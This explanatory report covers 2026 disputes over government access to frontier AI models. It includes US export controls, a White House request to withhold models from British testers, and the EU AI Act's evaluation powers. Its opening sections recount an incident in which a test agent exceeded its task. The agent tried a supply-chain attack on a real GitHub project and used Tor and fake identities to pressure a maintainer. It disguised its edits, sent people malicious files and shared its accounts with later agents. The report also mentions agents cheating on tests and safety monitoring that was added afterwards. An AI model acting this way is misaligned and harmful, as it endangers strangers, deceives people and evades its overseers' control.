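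On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes and found that it had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. The institute declared a security incident, and within an hour of the alert it had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

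A review of all 122 runs found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, dating from 25 to 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two, both in one run, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 therefore took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35, and the other five models in none of theirs. These figures are a poor guide to how often unsanctioned actions would happen elsewhere, because most of them were part of one long effort by a single agent, and some later agents reused what earlier ones had left behind.

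In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people will install. The agent researched a software project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent real people files and messages to persuade them, or their AI coding assistants, to run malicious code. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

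The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm. It also could not say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed everything was part of a fictional exercise.

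The test environment already had an internet connection, so no agent broke out of it or attacked the institute's other systems. The institute traced much of what happened to its own decisions. It had never told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible without exceeding the intended limits, although agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. The institute had not built live monitoring for the test, so general security software detected the traffic only after the agent had acted. The institute had accepted these risks with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough.

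The institute had some warning. A week before the alert, it had published a study of cheating in its cyber tests, and Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that every model had tried to cheat on at least some of them. In April the institute had described an agent that worked out, from inside a sealed environment, which organisation was testing it. Both findings were good reasons to stop assuming that a model would stay within the spirit of a task, though neither was as serious as attacking strangers on GitHub.

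### The institute's response

After stopping the related tests and cutting off internal access to its most capable models, the institute paused its highest-risk tests until around 1 October. It promised three main changes:

- Testers now have to justify giving a model internet access, which had been the default on cyber ranges, and the ranges are getting finer controls over what a model can reach.
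- New monitoring will watch each test as it runs and flag or block actions outside its limits.
- Testers will assume that a capable model may try to exceed its task, limit in advance what it could do, and check that the task can be solved as intended.

The institute also began searching its past tests for similar behaviour it might have missed. On 1 October it published an update on its security changes and the remaining work. The pause was separate from the White House's request that companies hold new models back from the British, but the two overlapped in September, so Britain might have missed some of that month's riskier testing even without the request.

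The tests on Zero Energy applied some of the new rules. They ran without internet access, and the institute monitored the models to keep them within the limits of the test. The set-up still had mistakes, including the faulty router settings, but this time the models could only use them to reach other parts of a simulated network.

The institute also based a test on the accident, using simulations that put no real maintainers at risk. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in these simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The original incident had mostly involved another company's model.

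### Reasons for caution and for trust

A host government could reasonably cite the July incident as grounds for denying foreigners access to its models. Anthropic and OpenAI had let the British switch off protections that ordinary customers have to accept. The models then ran in British government research systems, which American officials do not control. If the malicious code had got through, an American company's model could have harmed people who installed the software in any country, including the US.

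The institute acted quickly once it noticed the problem, but the unsanctioned actions had begun three days earlier. After the incident, Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief at the British government's cyber agency, the NCSC, said that relying on detection after the fact "will not be enough".

However, the argument supports better-run tests much more than American-only tests, because excluding the British would not have prevented any of the following incidents. In the same month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had reached outside systems during tests, and blamed a third party's faulty test set-up. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had broken into a real website during an evaluation involving the security firm Irregular, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and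 organisations during cyber tests*. The developers had told the models in that test that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access.

A host can also set conditions on access instead of refusing it. After hacking incidents involving its own Claude models, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its pre-release models for several weeks. It resumed them with a classifier. If a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action and alerts a person, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. A government could require foreign evaluators to use the same safeguard.

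The institute deserves credit for its openness. It named the models, counted the actions and published a technical report that included its own mistakes. Before publishing, it told GitHub and worked with it to notify the users the agent had contacted. It also planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and in October it published a further study of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. The institute could not have hidden everything, because the malicious submission was public. But the agent had used fake identities and Tor, so outsiders might never have connected the submission to a British government test.

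Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators suspected the incidents were a stunt to promote the developers' new tools. That is hard to reconcile with the institute's account, which blames much of the trouble on faulty prompts and missing monitoring. An evaluator that hides its accidents is more dangerous to a host government than one that reports them, because the host would keep handing over models without knowing the risk. Punishing the British for their disclosure would also give the next foreign evaluator a reason to hide its accidents.

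Anthropic thanked the institute for its leadership, and OpenAI called for better standards for test environments. OpenAI's later conduct is better evidence of trust than these statements, because companies tend to be polite about government partners. Within four months of the incident, OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6.2 Astra before release, again with the cyber safeguards off.

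## US limits on foreign access, June to October 2026

Over the summer and autumn of 2026, the US government barred all foreigners from two Anthropic models, then decided which organisations could regain access to one of them, and later asked two companies to withhold new models from the British. By the time OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the White House had withdrawn a request that might have kept British testers from accessing it. Several of these events were reported only by unnamed officials, so the table gives the evidence for each.

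| Date (2026) | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic's statement, confirmed by a US official |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls | Press reports of the department's decision |
| August | The White House finishes a voluntary testing framework | Press reports; the text is unpublished |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to US organisations only | Anthropic's announcement and a letter from the British institute's director |
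| By 24 September | The White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British | Unnamed American and British officials |
| 11 October | The White House drops the request | A newspaper report, then a British minister's remarks |
| November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra after a British test | OpenAI's statement and the institute's published results |

### The June restriction

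In June, Anthropic offered its newest model in two forms. Fable 5 had strict safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had looser safeguards and went to selected organisations. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, the company received an order to suspend access to both for every foreign national, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the US, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

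The reason for the order is unclear. According to Anthropic, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited national security but gave no details. The department did not publish his letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. In the evidence it saw, the technique involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, and the model found a few simple flaws that were already known. Anthropic said that other models on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak.

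Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the warning came from a researcher at Amazon and that the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed it to officials. Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that at least one security researcher who saw the work called it defensive research and rejected the word "jailbreak". Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic said the government had never raised this concern.

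Neither the jailbreak nor the fear of Chinese copying explains why the order covered people from friendly countries. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, and a fear of Chinese copying is a reason to bar Chinese users. The government probably wanted to act within hours and used export controls, which apply to foreigners, because they were the quickest tool it had. A member of the House of Lords made a similar argument in a debate on 16 June, saying that the Americans had used the legislation available to them and had no hidden agenda (reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

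### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed letter", which the Commerce Department sends to tell one company that it needs a licence for particular exports, without writing a general rule. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the law firm Mayer Brown identified two legal grounds in the letter. The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is the export regulations, which let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

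Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern about foreign intelligence services some factual basis. But it considered the order new in three ways:

- The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology.
- It counted remote use of the model as an export. In opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that companies still rely on, it had taken the view that using software on someone else's server is not an export if no code or technology changes hands. Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that it did not have that power already.
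- The rules on military intelligence concern specific countries, but the order covered every foreigner in the world.

Remote use matters most to foreign evaluators, because they test closed models remotely. If every query counts as an export, the US government can require a licence for any British test of an American model, whether the testers use a chat interface or a helpful-only version.

Legion, a legal software start-up whose developers in Canada lost access, sued the government on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers, SC Media UK reported. The controls ended a week later, so the courts may never rule on the question. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department and the National Security Council, also examined the "unprecedented" controls (Egan, 2026, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*). Hoefer worried that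 one-off orders like this one add up to a policy that nobody has debated in public.

### Reactions in Britain and Europe

Britain asked for an exemption and did not get one. As Keir Starmer, then the prime minister, was meeting Trump at the G7 summit in France, a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption, The Next Web reported. There were also attempts at the summit to negotiate a scheme that would give "trusted partners" access to the most capable models, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

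The European Union was in a worse position than Britain, which had tested both models before their launch. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days. The European Commission responded that security was a shared problem and that the measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of a Financial Times report. Other governments complained that the ban in effect punished America's allies.

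The Commission's argument about discrimination had some merit, although the order did not single out allies. The order treated a British government tester the same as a Chinese intelligence officer, which was the problem for a government that had spent three years building a testing partnership with Washington.

British analysts took the episode as a warning. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* suggested that the order might be an early sign of governments treating AI development as a security matter. A University of Surrey paper recommended that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other, because a commercial contract offers no protection when the seller's government intervenes.

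### How the controls ended

On 26 June, two weeks after the order, Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. He had decided that there were "appropriate safeguards" to let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5. Listed organisations no longer needed a licence for that model, though Fable 5 remained unavailable. The exemption also covered the organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Anthropic described the users as US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

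OpenAI accepted a similar arrangement on the same day without a formal order. The White House had asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6, SC Media UK reported. OpenAI showed the government what its new models could do and released them first to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a process for future releases.

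The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). They had lasted 18 days. Fable 5 became available again the next day, but Mythos 5 remained available only to approved organisations. To end the dispute, Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the US government more early access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

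The lists of approved users brought the US closer to controlling access than the ban had, because they let officials choose who got access rather than only keep people out. The companies still proposed partners, though, and as far as anyone has reported, neither company had to accept one it did not want.

Fable 5 also returned with a system for checking users' nationality. In June the government could not cut off foreigners without cutting off Americans too, and the disruption at home was probably one reason the controls ended so soon. If the checks work, a future order could apply only to foreigners, and the government would have less reason to lift it quickly.

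### Whether British testers lost access in June

The institute finished its pre-release work before the order arrived. Anthropic said that the institute, the US government and private testers had tested Fable's safeguards by attacking them in the weeks before launch. On 16 June a government minister told the Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with early access to both models.

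She told peers that both models were unavailable worldwide and that the government was in touch with Washington, but she did not say whether the institute still had access. The order had no published exception for government testers, and the exemptions of 26 June went to American organisations. The institute therefore very probably lost access to both models for two to three weeks, though no official has confirmed this. July's accident involved Mythos 5, which shows that the institute was running that model again by 25 July at the latest.

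The institute therefore lost some follow-up work but no pre-release test. In the debate, one peer said the institute had found ways around the safeguards before launch, including ways to extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The minister did not dispute this, but replied that the institute had tested the models and, with the National Cyber Security Centre, had advised companies on protecting themselves. Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which is compatible with the peer's account if the British methods worked only for some requests.

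British experts had studied the model for weeks but could only advise on its weaknesses. One American company's warning to the US government led to the model's removal from the market.

### The unpublished framework

In August the White House finished the voluntary testing framework that the president had ordered in June, but had not published it by 10 September, CBS News reported.

If the framework keeps the order's 30-day head start for American agencies, the September request to OpenAI and Anthropic may have been a routine application of it. But outsiders cannot check whether the British institute counts as one of the order's "trusted partners", whether 30 days is the maximum or the normal wait, or what happens when a company wants to launch sooner. Foreign evaluators that have not seen these rules cannot plan several weeks of tests around them.

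According to Minval Politika, the Financial Times reported in August that the British Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models.

### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and presented it as its most advanced model for biology and cybersecurity, two of the areas the British institute most wants to test. The model had relaxed safeguards, and only vetted American organisations received it. ITPro reported that Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time.

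Anthropic's announcement is the best evidence of the government's role in this. The company wrote that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to give more partners access, at home and abroad, as quickly as possible. So officials had some say in who would get the model next, but the announcement does not show who decided to leave foreigners out at the start.

Some British officials suspected that Anthropic had acted at the administration's request. They had little evidence at the time, and a British government source who told the Financial Times about the suspicion could not confirm it. Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit. The company had just been through a dispute with the Commerce Department, was still in a legal battle with the Department of War, and was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Even without a request,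 it might have decided that a British test was not worth another dispute.

The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, gave the fullest official account in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business and trade. Byrne (2026), in a letter headed *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, had complained on 7 September that the committee had been asking to meet the institute since July, but he did not mention Mythos 5.1. De Zoete wrote, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US" had Mythos 5.1, and that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

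De Zoete's account shows that Anthropic had not singled Britain out and that three years of cooperation had earned the institute no special treatment. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks but also did not get 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

### The September request

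On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. According to Stan's (2026) summary of the report, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cyber policy. Trump had met the new British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations two days before the report.

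All the direct evidence comes from anonymous sources. Politico's main source was a senior administration official, and a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. The two companies declined to comment to the outlets that asked them, and the White House did not reply. Nobody has published the request.

Press accounts differ on how forceful the government was. Politico wrote that the White House had "asked" the companies, Bloomberg wrote that the administration had "told" them, and LBC described a ban. No report mentions a legal order like the one in June. But Anthropic had seen in June that the government could act against a company within an afternoon, so a request may have been enough.

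Mythos 5.1 is the only model that the British institute is known to have missed, and it is unclear whether it missed others. Politico cited Mythos 5.1 when it wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. ITPro linked the request to the models the companies launched on 22 September (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna), but had no confirmation from either company.

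### Whether this was the policy for "every new frontier model"

Defending the request, the senior official told Politico that American review first "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The record supports only a narrow reading of this claim.

The institute tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch and GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September. A policy barring foreign access before release would have ruled out all three tests. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for hacking, so the model can't have been exempt because it was less dangerous than Mythos 5.1.

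The claim could be true if the official meant only that American agencies go first. American agencies may have tested GPT-6 Astra for a while before the British joined in ahead of the launch. The Cabinet Office and de Zoete both confirmed that the British test took place, but neither is quoted on when the Americans started. The 30-day head start in the June executive order suggests that the White House had for months wanted American agencies to go first.

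American organisations had been using Mythos 5.1 for more than three weeks when Politico published its story, and the British still did not have it, which is hard to explain even on this reading. Either the American review was very slow or the restriction was meant to do more than set the order of testing. Most likely, the White House generally preferred to go first but began to press this on the companies as a rule only around September.

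### The American security argument

The senior official's stated aim was to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. This is a serious argument, because a model that can find unknown software flaws is most dangerous before anyone has repaired them, and each additional tester during that time adds a place from which the model or its findings could leak. An American official who knew of the institute's July accident could have wanted the US to have access first for security reasons alone, without any protectionist motive.

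The US government can also fairly claim more responsibility than the British government. The public would blame it first if an American model crippled a power grid, and the British government has no duty to protect American networks.

But the argument supports a short head start much better than an indefinite hold, because the American government can start repairs while the British test. Britain is also far from the weakest point in the models' security. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that the AI companies themselves could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. Denying remote access to a few dozen British testers does little to prevent such theft.

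### The British objection

The strongest British argument for early access is the same as the American one, that hospitals, banks and ministries run software with flaws that a new model can find on the day it launches. If only American agencies see a model early, American networks get repaired first, leaving British ones exposed at launch. In two pilot projects, the British government used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in its systems, NDTV Profit reported.

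In late November, hackers using AI attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, and millions of benefit claimants still could not use many of its online services on the fifth day, according to TRT Haber. The government had not said who was behind the attack, and there is no evidence that earlier access to any model would have prevented it.

British officials also argued that excluding the institute would make the models less safe for everyone. "These risks do not stop at national borders", a Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro. British testers have found weaknesses in American models that the American centre did not report, so delaying the British test until after launch would leave such weaknesses in place for American users as well.

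Part of British officials' concern was that the country would fall behind economically if it lost access to the most capable models. This is a reason for British companies to want the models, but it does little to justify early access for a testing institute. It also gives some support to Americans who see access as a commercial favour.

The two positions could be reconciled if American agencies had a model to themselves for a week or two and the British then tested it before launch. GPT-6 Astra may have been tested in roughly this order. The arrangement fails if the American review leaves the British no time to test before launch, or if only American organisations have access to a model indefinitely, as happened with Mythos 5.1.

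### The October reversal

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed course and would again let American developers share unreleased models with the institute. The restored access covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Butcher's summary of the report. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) noted that Trump's representatives and the two American companies in the original story did not immediately respond to Reuters.

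Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed the result the next day but said Britain had been working with the US government "to retain access", which suggests that Britain had never lost it. This was consistent with the ministers' earlier refusal to confirm any wide loss of access. His wording also spared the White House from admitting a retreat.

The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying for the reversal, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers and technology executives had talked. Neither account mentions anything Britain gave in return. Reuters saw the reversal as part of a softer American line on AI safety, since Trump's new AI task force had told developers two days earlier to report security incidents. But Burnham wants common global standards for frontier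 AI and Trump opposes them, so access could become a bargaining chip if that disagreement gets worse.

No written agreement is publicly known. The accounts of 11 and 12 October do not cite one, and when Bloomberg pressed Narayan on how long any deal would last, he spoke only of "the conversations we've had". He was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models, but he also warned about relying on another country's technology. His caution was justified, because the White House made its request without publishing anything and could do so again, and the Commerce Department has never given up the legal theory behind the June order.

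A written agreement could specify how long the American head start lasts and whether a release to American organisations alone counts as a release. The GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.1 cases differ on both points. A government could still break or reinterpret the agreement.

### Access since the reversal

Narayan named only one of the models the institute was testing on 12 October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express noted that he did not list the others. The September reports had named OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google, so the test of Argon did not show that those two companies had resumed sharing new models.

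The British test of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI said took place before the November release, is much better evidence about that company. The model was tested with its cyber safeguards switched off, so it was exactly the kind the White House had wanted to review first. It is not publicly known whether American agencies had already tested it, so the US-first rule may well survive in a milder form that leaves the British time to test models before launch.

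The evidence is weaker for Anthropic. The Telegraph reported that the restored access included the company, but this only allows Anthropic to give the institute access and doesn't require it to. The institute's December results covered only OpenAI's models, and its October study was of Mythos 5, which it already had in July. Neither shows that Anthropic has given the institute Mythos 5.1 or any later model before release.

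De Zoete's team had shown Burnham its results before publication, and on 30 November the prime minister said it was time to draw a clear line to keep AI under human control. The King had called a summit on AI safety at Buckingham Palace for 4 December. In early December, British access to American models still depended on the goodwill of the companies and the White House.

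## Governments without an invitation: shared exercises and legal powers

Britain has no right to test American models, but it has agreements with the companies that build them. Most governments have neither the right nor the agreements. Some have practised testing together on publicly available models, and the European Union has passed a law that lets its officials demand access. There is no public evidence that either approach has given a government access to a frontier model before its release.

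### The network's joint exercises

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with institutes from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU. In late 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The members have published three joint exercises.

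| Results published | Who ran the tests | Models | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B (open-weight) | School maths, reading, languages |
| June 2025 | Singapore, with repeat runs by Australia and Japan | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (both open-weight) | Safeguards in ten languages |
| July 2025 | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | Mainly one closed and one open-weight model, both unnamed | Fraud and leaks by AI agents |
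| July 2025 (same exercise) | UK, EU and Australia | Two openly released models, both unnamed | Hacking by AI agents |

The first exercise tested whether three institutes would get the same score from the same model. On a set of school maths problems, their initial scores were 96.4% for the American team, 94.8% for the British and 89.9% for Singapore's (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The teams shared their code, read each other's records and found that their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and allowed the model different amounts of reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

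Deliberate choices caused a bigger gap on a reading test. The Americans told the model to reason step by step and spent time improving their instructions, and it scored 82.7. The British gave it basic instructions and got 73.3, while Singapore got 77.5. Both approaches are defensible, because the American approach comes closer to the model's limit and the British to what a casual user would see. But the gap was larger than most of those between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and older models in that autumn's US-UK tests, so a government can learn little from another's score without knowing what instructions the model was given.

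The later exercises reveal less about differences between countries, because the members divided the work instead of repeating it. In the second, Singapore ran the tests and the other members helped to translate more than 6,000 prompts and grade the answers. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, but within about 10 to 15% of the English results. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. A tester who didn't read the language could easily mistake the warning for a refusal.

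The third exercise, reported in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tested two models as agents on tasks involving fraud or private information in nine languages. The larger, closed model passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller, open-weight one passed 14% to 35%. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't complete it, so some failures reflected limited ability rather than unsafe behavior. The AI graders disagreed with human graders on 15% to 41% of tasks, usually because the AI graders were too lenient.

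The Canadian testers found that the agents resisted malicious instructions planted in a file or web page better in Farsi than in English. The testers suspected this was only because the models were worse at following Farsi instructions, and expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they improved.

In the hacking tests, the British, European and Australian teams agreed on a common set-up, then varied one setting at a time. Changing the agent's instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference. Problems with the test machines may have mattered more, since signs of them appeared in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One task from a public benchmark had the wrong file name in its prompt, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail.

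The US did not take part in the second or third exercise, although the hacking teams used an American version of the Cybench challenges.

### Whether any exercise used an unreleased model

Almost certainly none of these exercises used an unreleased model. Llama, Mistral Large and Gemma were public, and so were both models in the hacking tests. The only model that might have been unreleased is the closed one in the fraud tests, which Seah and colleagues do not name. Singapore and South Korea both ran it, South Korea at eleven different settings, and testers from several governments read its output. A developer would be unlikely to expose an unreleased model that widely for a study of testing methods.

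Open-weight models suited the network because nobody had to ask a developer's permission and every institute could run the same model. But the results provide little information about the next frontier model.

### What the Seoul meeting added

The network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, had just finished its first guidance document when its members met in Seoul in July 2026, but they did not announce a new joint test. The guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) covers automated tests and is for outside evaluators in general, not just governments. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it explains how to choose a benchmark, keep results comparable, draw out a model's abilities and find faults in the set-up. These problems had produced three different maths scores in 2024.

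Some members also published their own essays. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as open as they can about their methods but withhold weapons-related test questions and details of jailbreaks. France's institute recommended first identifying the decision a test will inform, then starting with cheap tests to see whether expensive ones are worthwhile. The network plans further guidance, mainly on AI agents.

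AISI listed no further network exercise among its publications up to late October 2026. Meanwhile, it made separate agreements with Australia on evaluation methods and research findings, and with Germany on AI safety and security.

None of this gives a government access to a developer's unreleased model, but it could help a government that gets access at short notice. A tester who has a model for two weeks would lose half that time if it took a week to discover that the software was cutting the answers short.

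### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has separate rules for general-purpose models. The strictest rules are for models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses this risk. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since 2 August 2026.

Article 92 gives the Commission's AI Office two grounds for evaluating a model, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* reproduces. It can check whether the developer is obeying the Act if the documents it has supplied are not enough. It can also investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. An evaluation would go roughly as follows:

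1. The AI Office may first talk to the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.
2. It consults a board of representatives from the member states.
3. The Commission sends the developer a request that states the legal basis, purpose and reasons, sets a deadline, and mentions the fines for refusing access.
4. The developer opens the model through an API (a channel that lets other software query it) or by other technical means, including access to source code, as the European Commission's *Article 92* page sets out.
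5. The Commission's staff, or outside experts whom it appoints, test the model.

The Commission has enforcement powers that the British institute lacks. It can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If it finds a serious risk, it can also require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

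Article 92 mentions source code but not weights. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports that a draft of the detailed rules would have let the Commission inspect weights and the computers that host the model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the final rules took effect on 10 August 2026 and cover the technical means of giving access, how experts are chosen and how confidential information is protected. If the final rules are as broad as the draft, the Commission can demand more than the British institute has ever asked for.

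### Models that are not yet on the market

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, according to the copy published by the Future of Life Institute. The Commission therefore cannot order a developer to hand over a model in the weeks before launch, when British evaluators usually test.

The Commission gets some early warning because a developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10^25 threshold, which can happen well before release. The developer must also run its own tests, including adversarial ones, on a model with systemic risk. The Commission can use what it learns to ask for early access, but the company is free to refuse.

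Staged releases make the boundary less clear. Under the Act, a developer puts a model on the market when it first supplies the model for use in the EU as part of its business, even free of charge. If a company gives a new model to a few European banks months before the general release, the Commission could reasonably argue that it already has the power to evaluate the model. The power is only a few months old, so it is hard to predict whether the courts would agree.

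### Military and state-run models

The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company runs them. Because the use must be exclusive, if a developer sells a model to European hospitals, the Act covers that use even if an army uses the same model. The exclusion also refers to AI systems, meaning finished products, not the general-purpose models inside them, so lawyers could dispute whether it covers a bare model that a developer supplies only to a defence ministry.

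The Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities, so a nationalized developer that sold its model in Europe would face the same demands as Anthropic or OpenAI. The fines might hurt a state-owned developer less, though. If it gave its model away in Europe, its turnover could be so low that the maximum fine would be €15 million, which a government could easily afford.

A state-run model that nobody offers in the EU would fall outside the Commission's evaluation power even without the military exclusion. The rules for general-purpose models apply to developers that put their models on the EU market, wherever the developers are based. The Act also covers some foreign AI systems if people in the EU use their output, but this applies to finished systems and does not let the Commission inspect a foreign government's model.

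### The EU's wait for Mythos

The EU's dealings with Anthropic in 2026 give some idea of how much a legal power adds. In April the company gave a preview of Mythos to a small group of mostly American companies. The Commission tried for weeks to get access too, without success, while OpenAI shared a hacking-focused version of GPT-5.5 with the AI Office, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that once the AI Office's powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access if it needed it, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

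Commission officials planned a visit to San Francisco in May. One person familiar with the plans said the US government would probably have to approve any access for the EU, according to the Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*. The person said this weeks before the June export controls, so at least some of those involved already thought Washington had a say.

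At the end of May, Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a place in Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use Mythos to find and fix security flaws. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) described ENISA as the first EU agency to get access. But the two sides were still arguing over the terms when the US barred foreigners from the model. On 1 July, the day after the controls ended, the Commission confirmed that the offer had not yet led to any effective access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

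ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, about five weeks after the Commission's powers began. The timing suggests the law may have helped, but the evidence is weak. In Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), Regnier credited "constructive engagement" and did not mention a legal demand. Anthropic had made its offer in May, when the Commission could not yet fine anyone. But a company that expects a demand in August has a reason to make an offer in May, so the law could have had an effect before those powers began.

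ENISA got access to Mythos 5 three months after its launch, whereas the British institute, which has no legal powers, had tested it before launch. The Act could not have helped the EU get access to Mythos 5.1 either, because Anthropic supplied that model only to American organisations and so never put it on the European market.

### Early access for other governments

Regnier told reporters that ENISA has also had access to OpenAI's most advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra (Sfrijan, 2026, *UE obține acces la Mythos 5*). He spoke a week after Astra's launch, and it is unclear whether ENISA had access before the launch.

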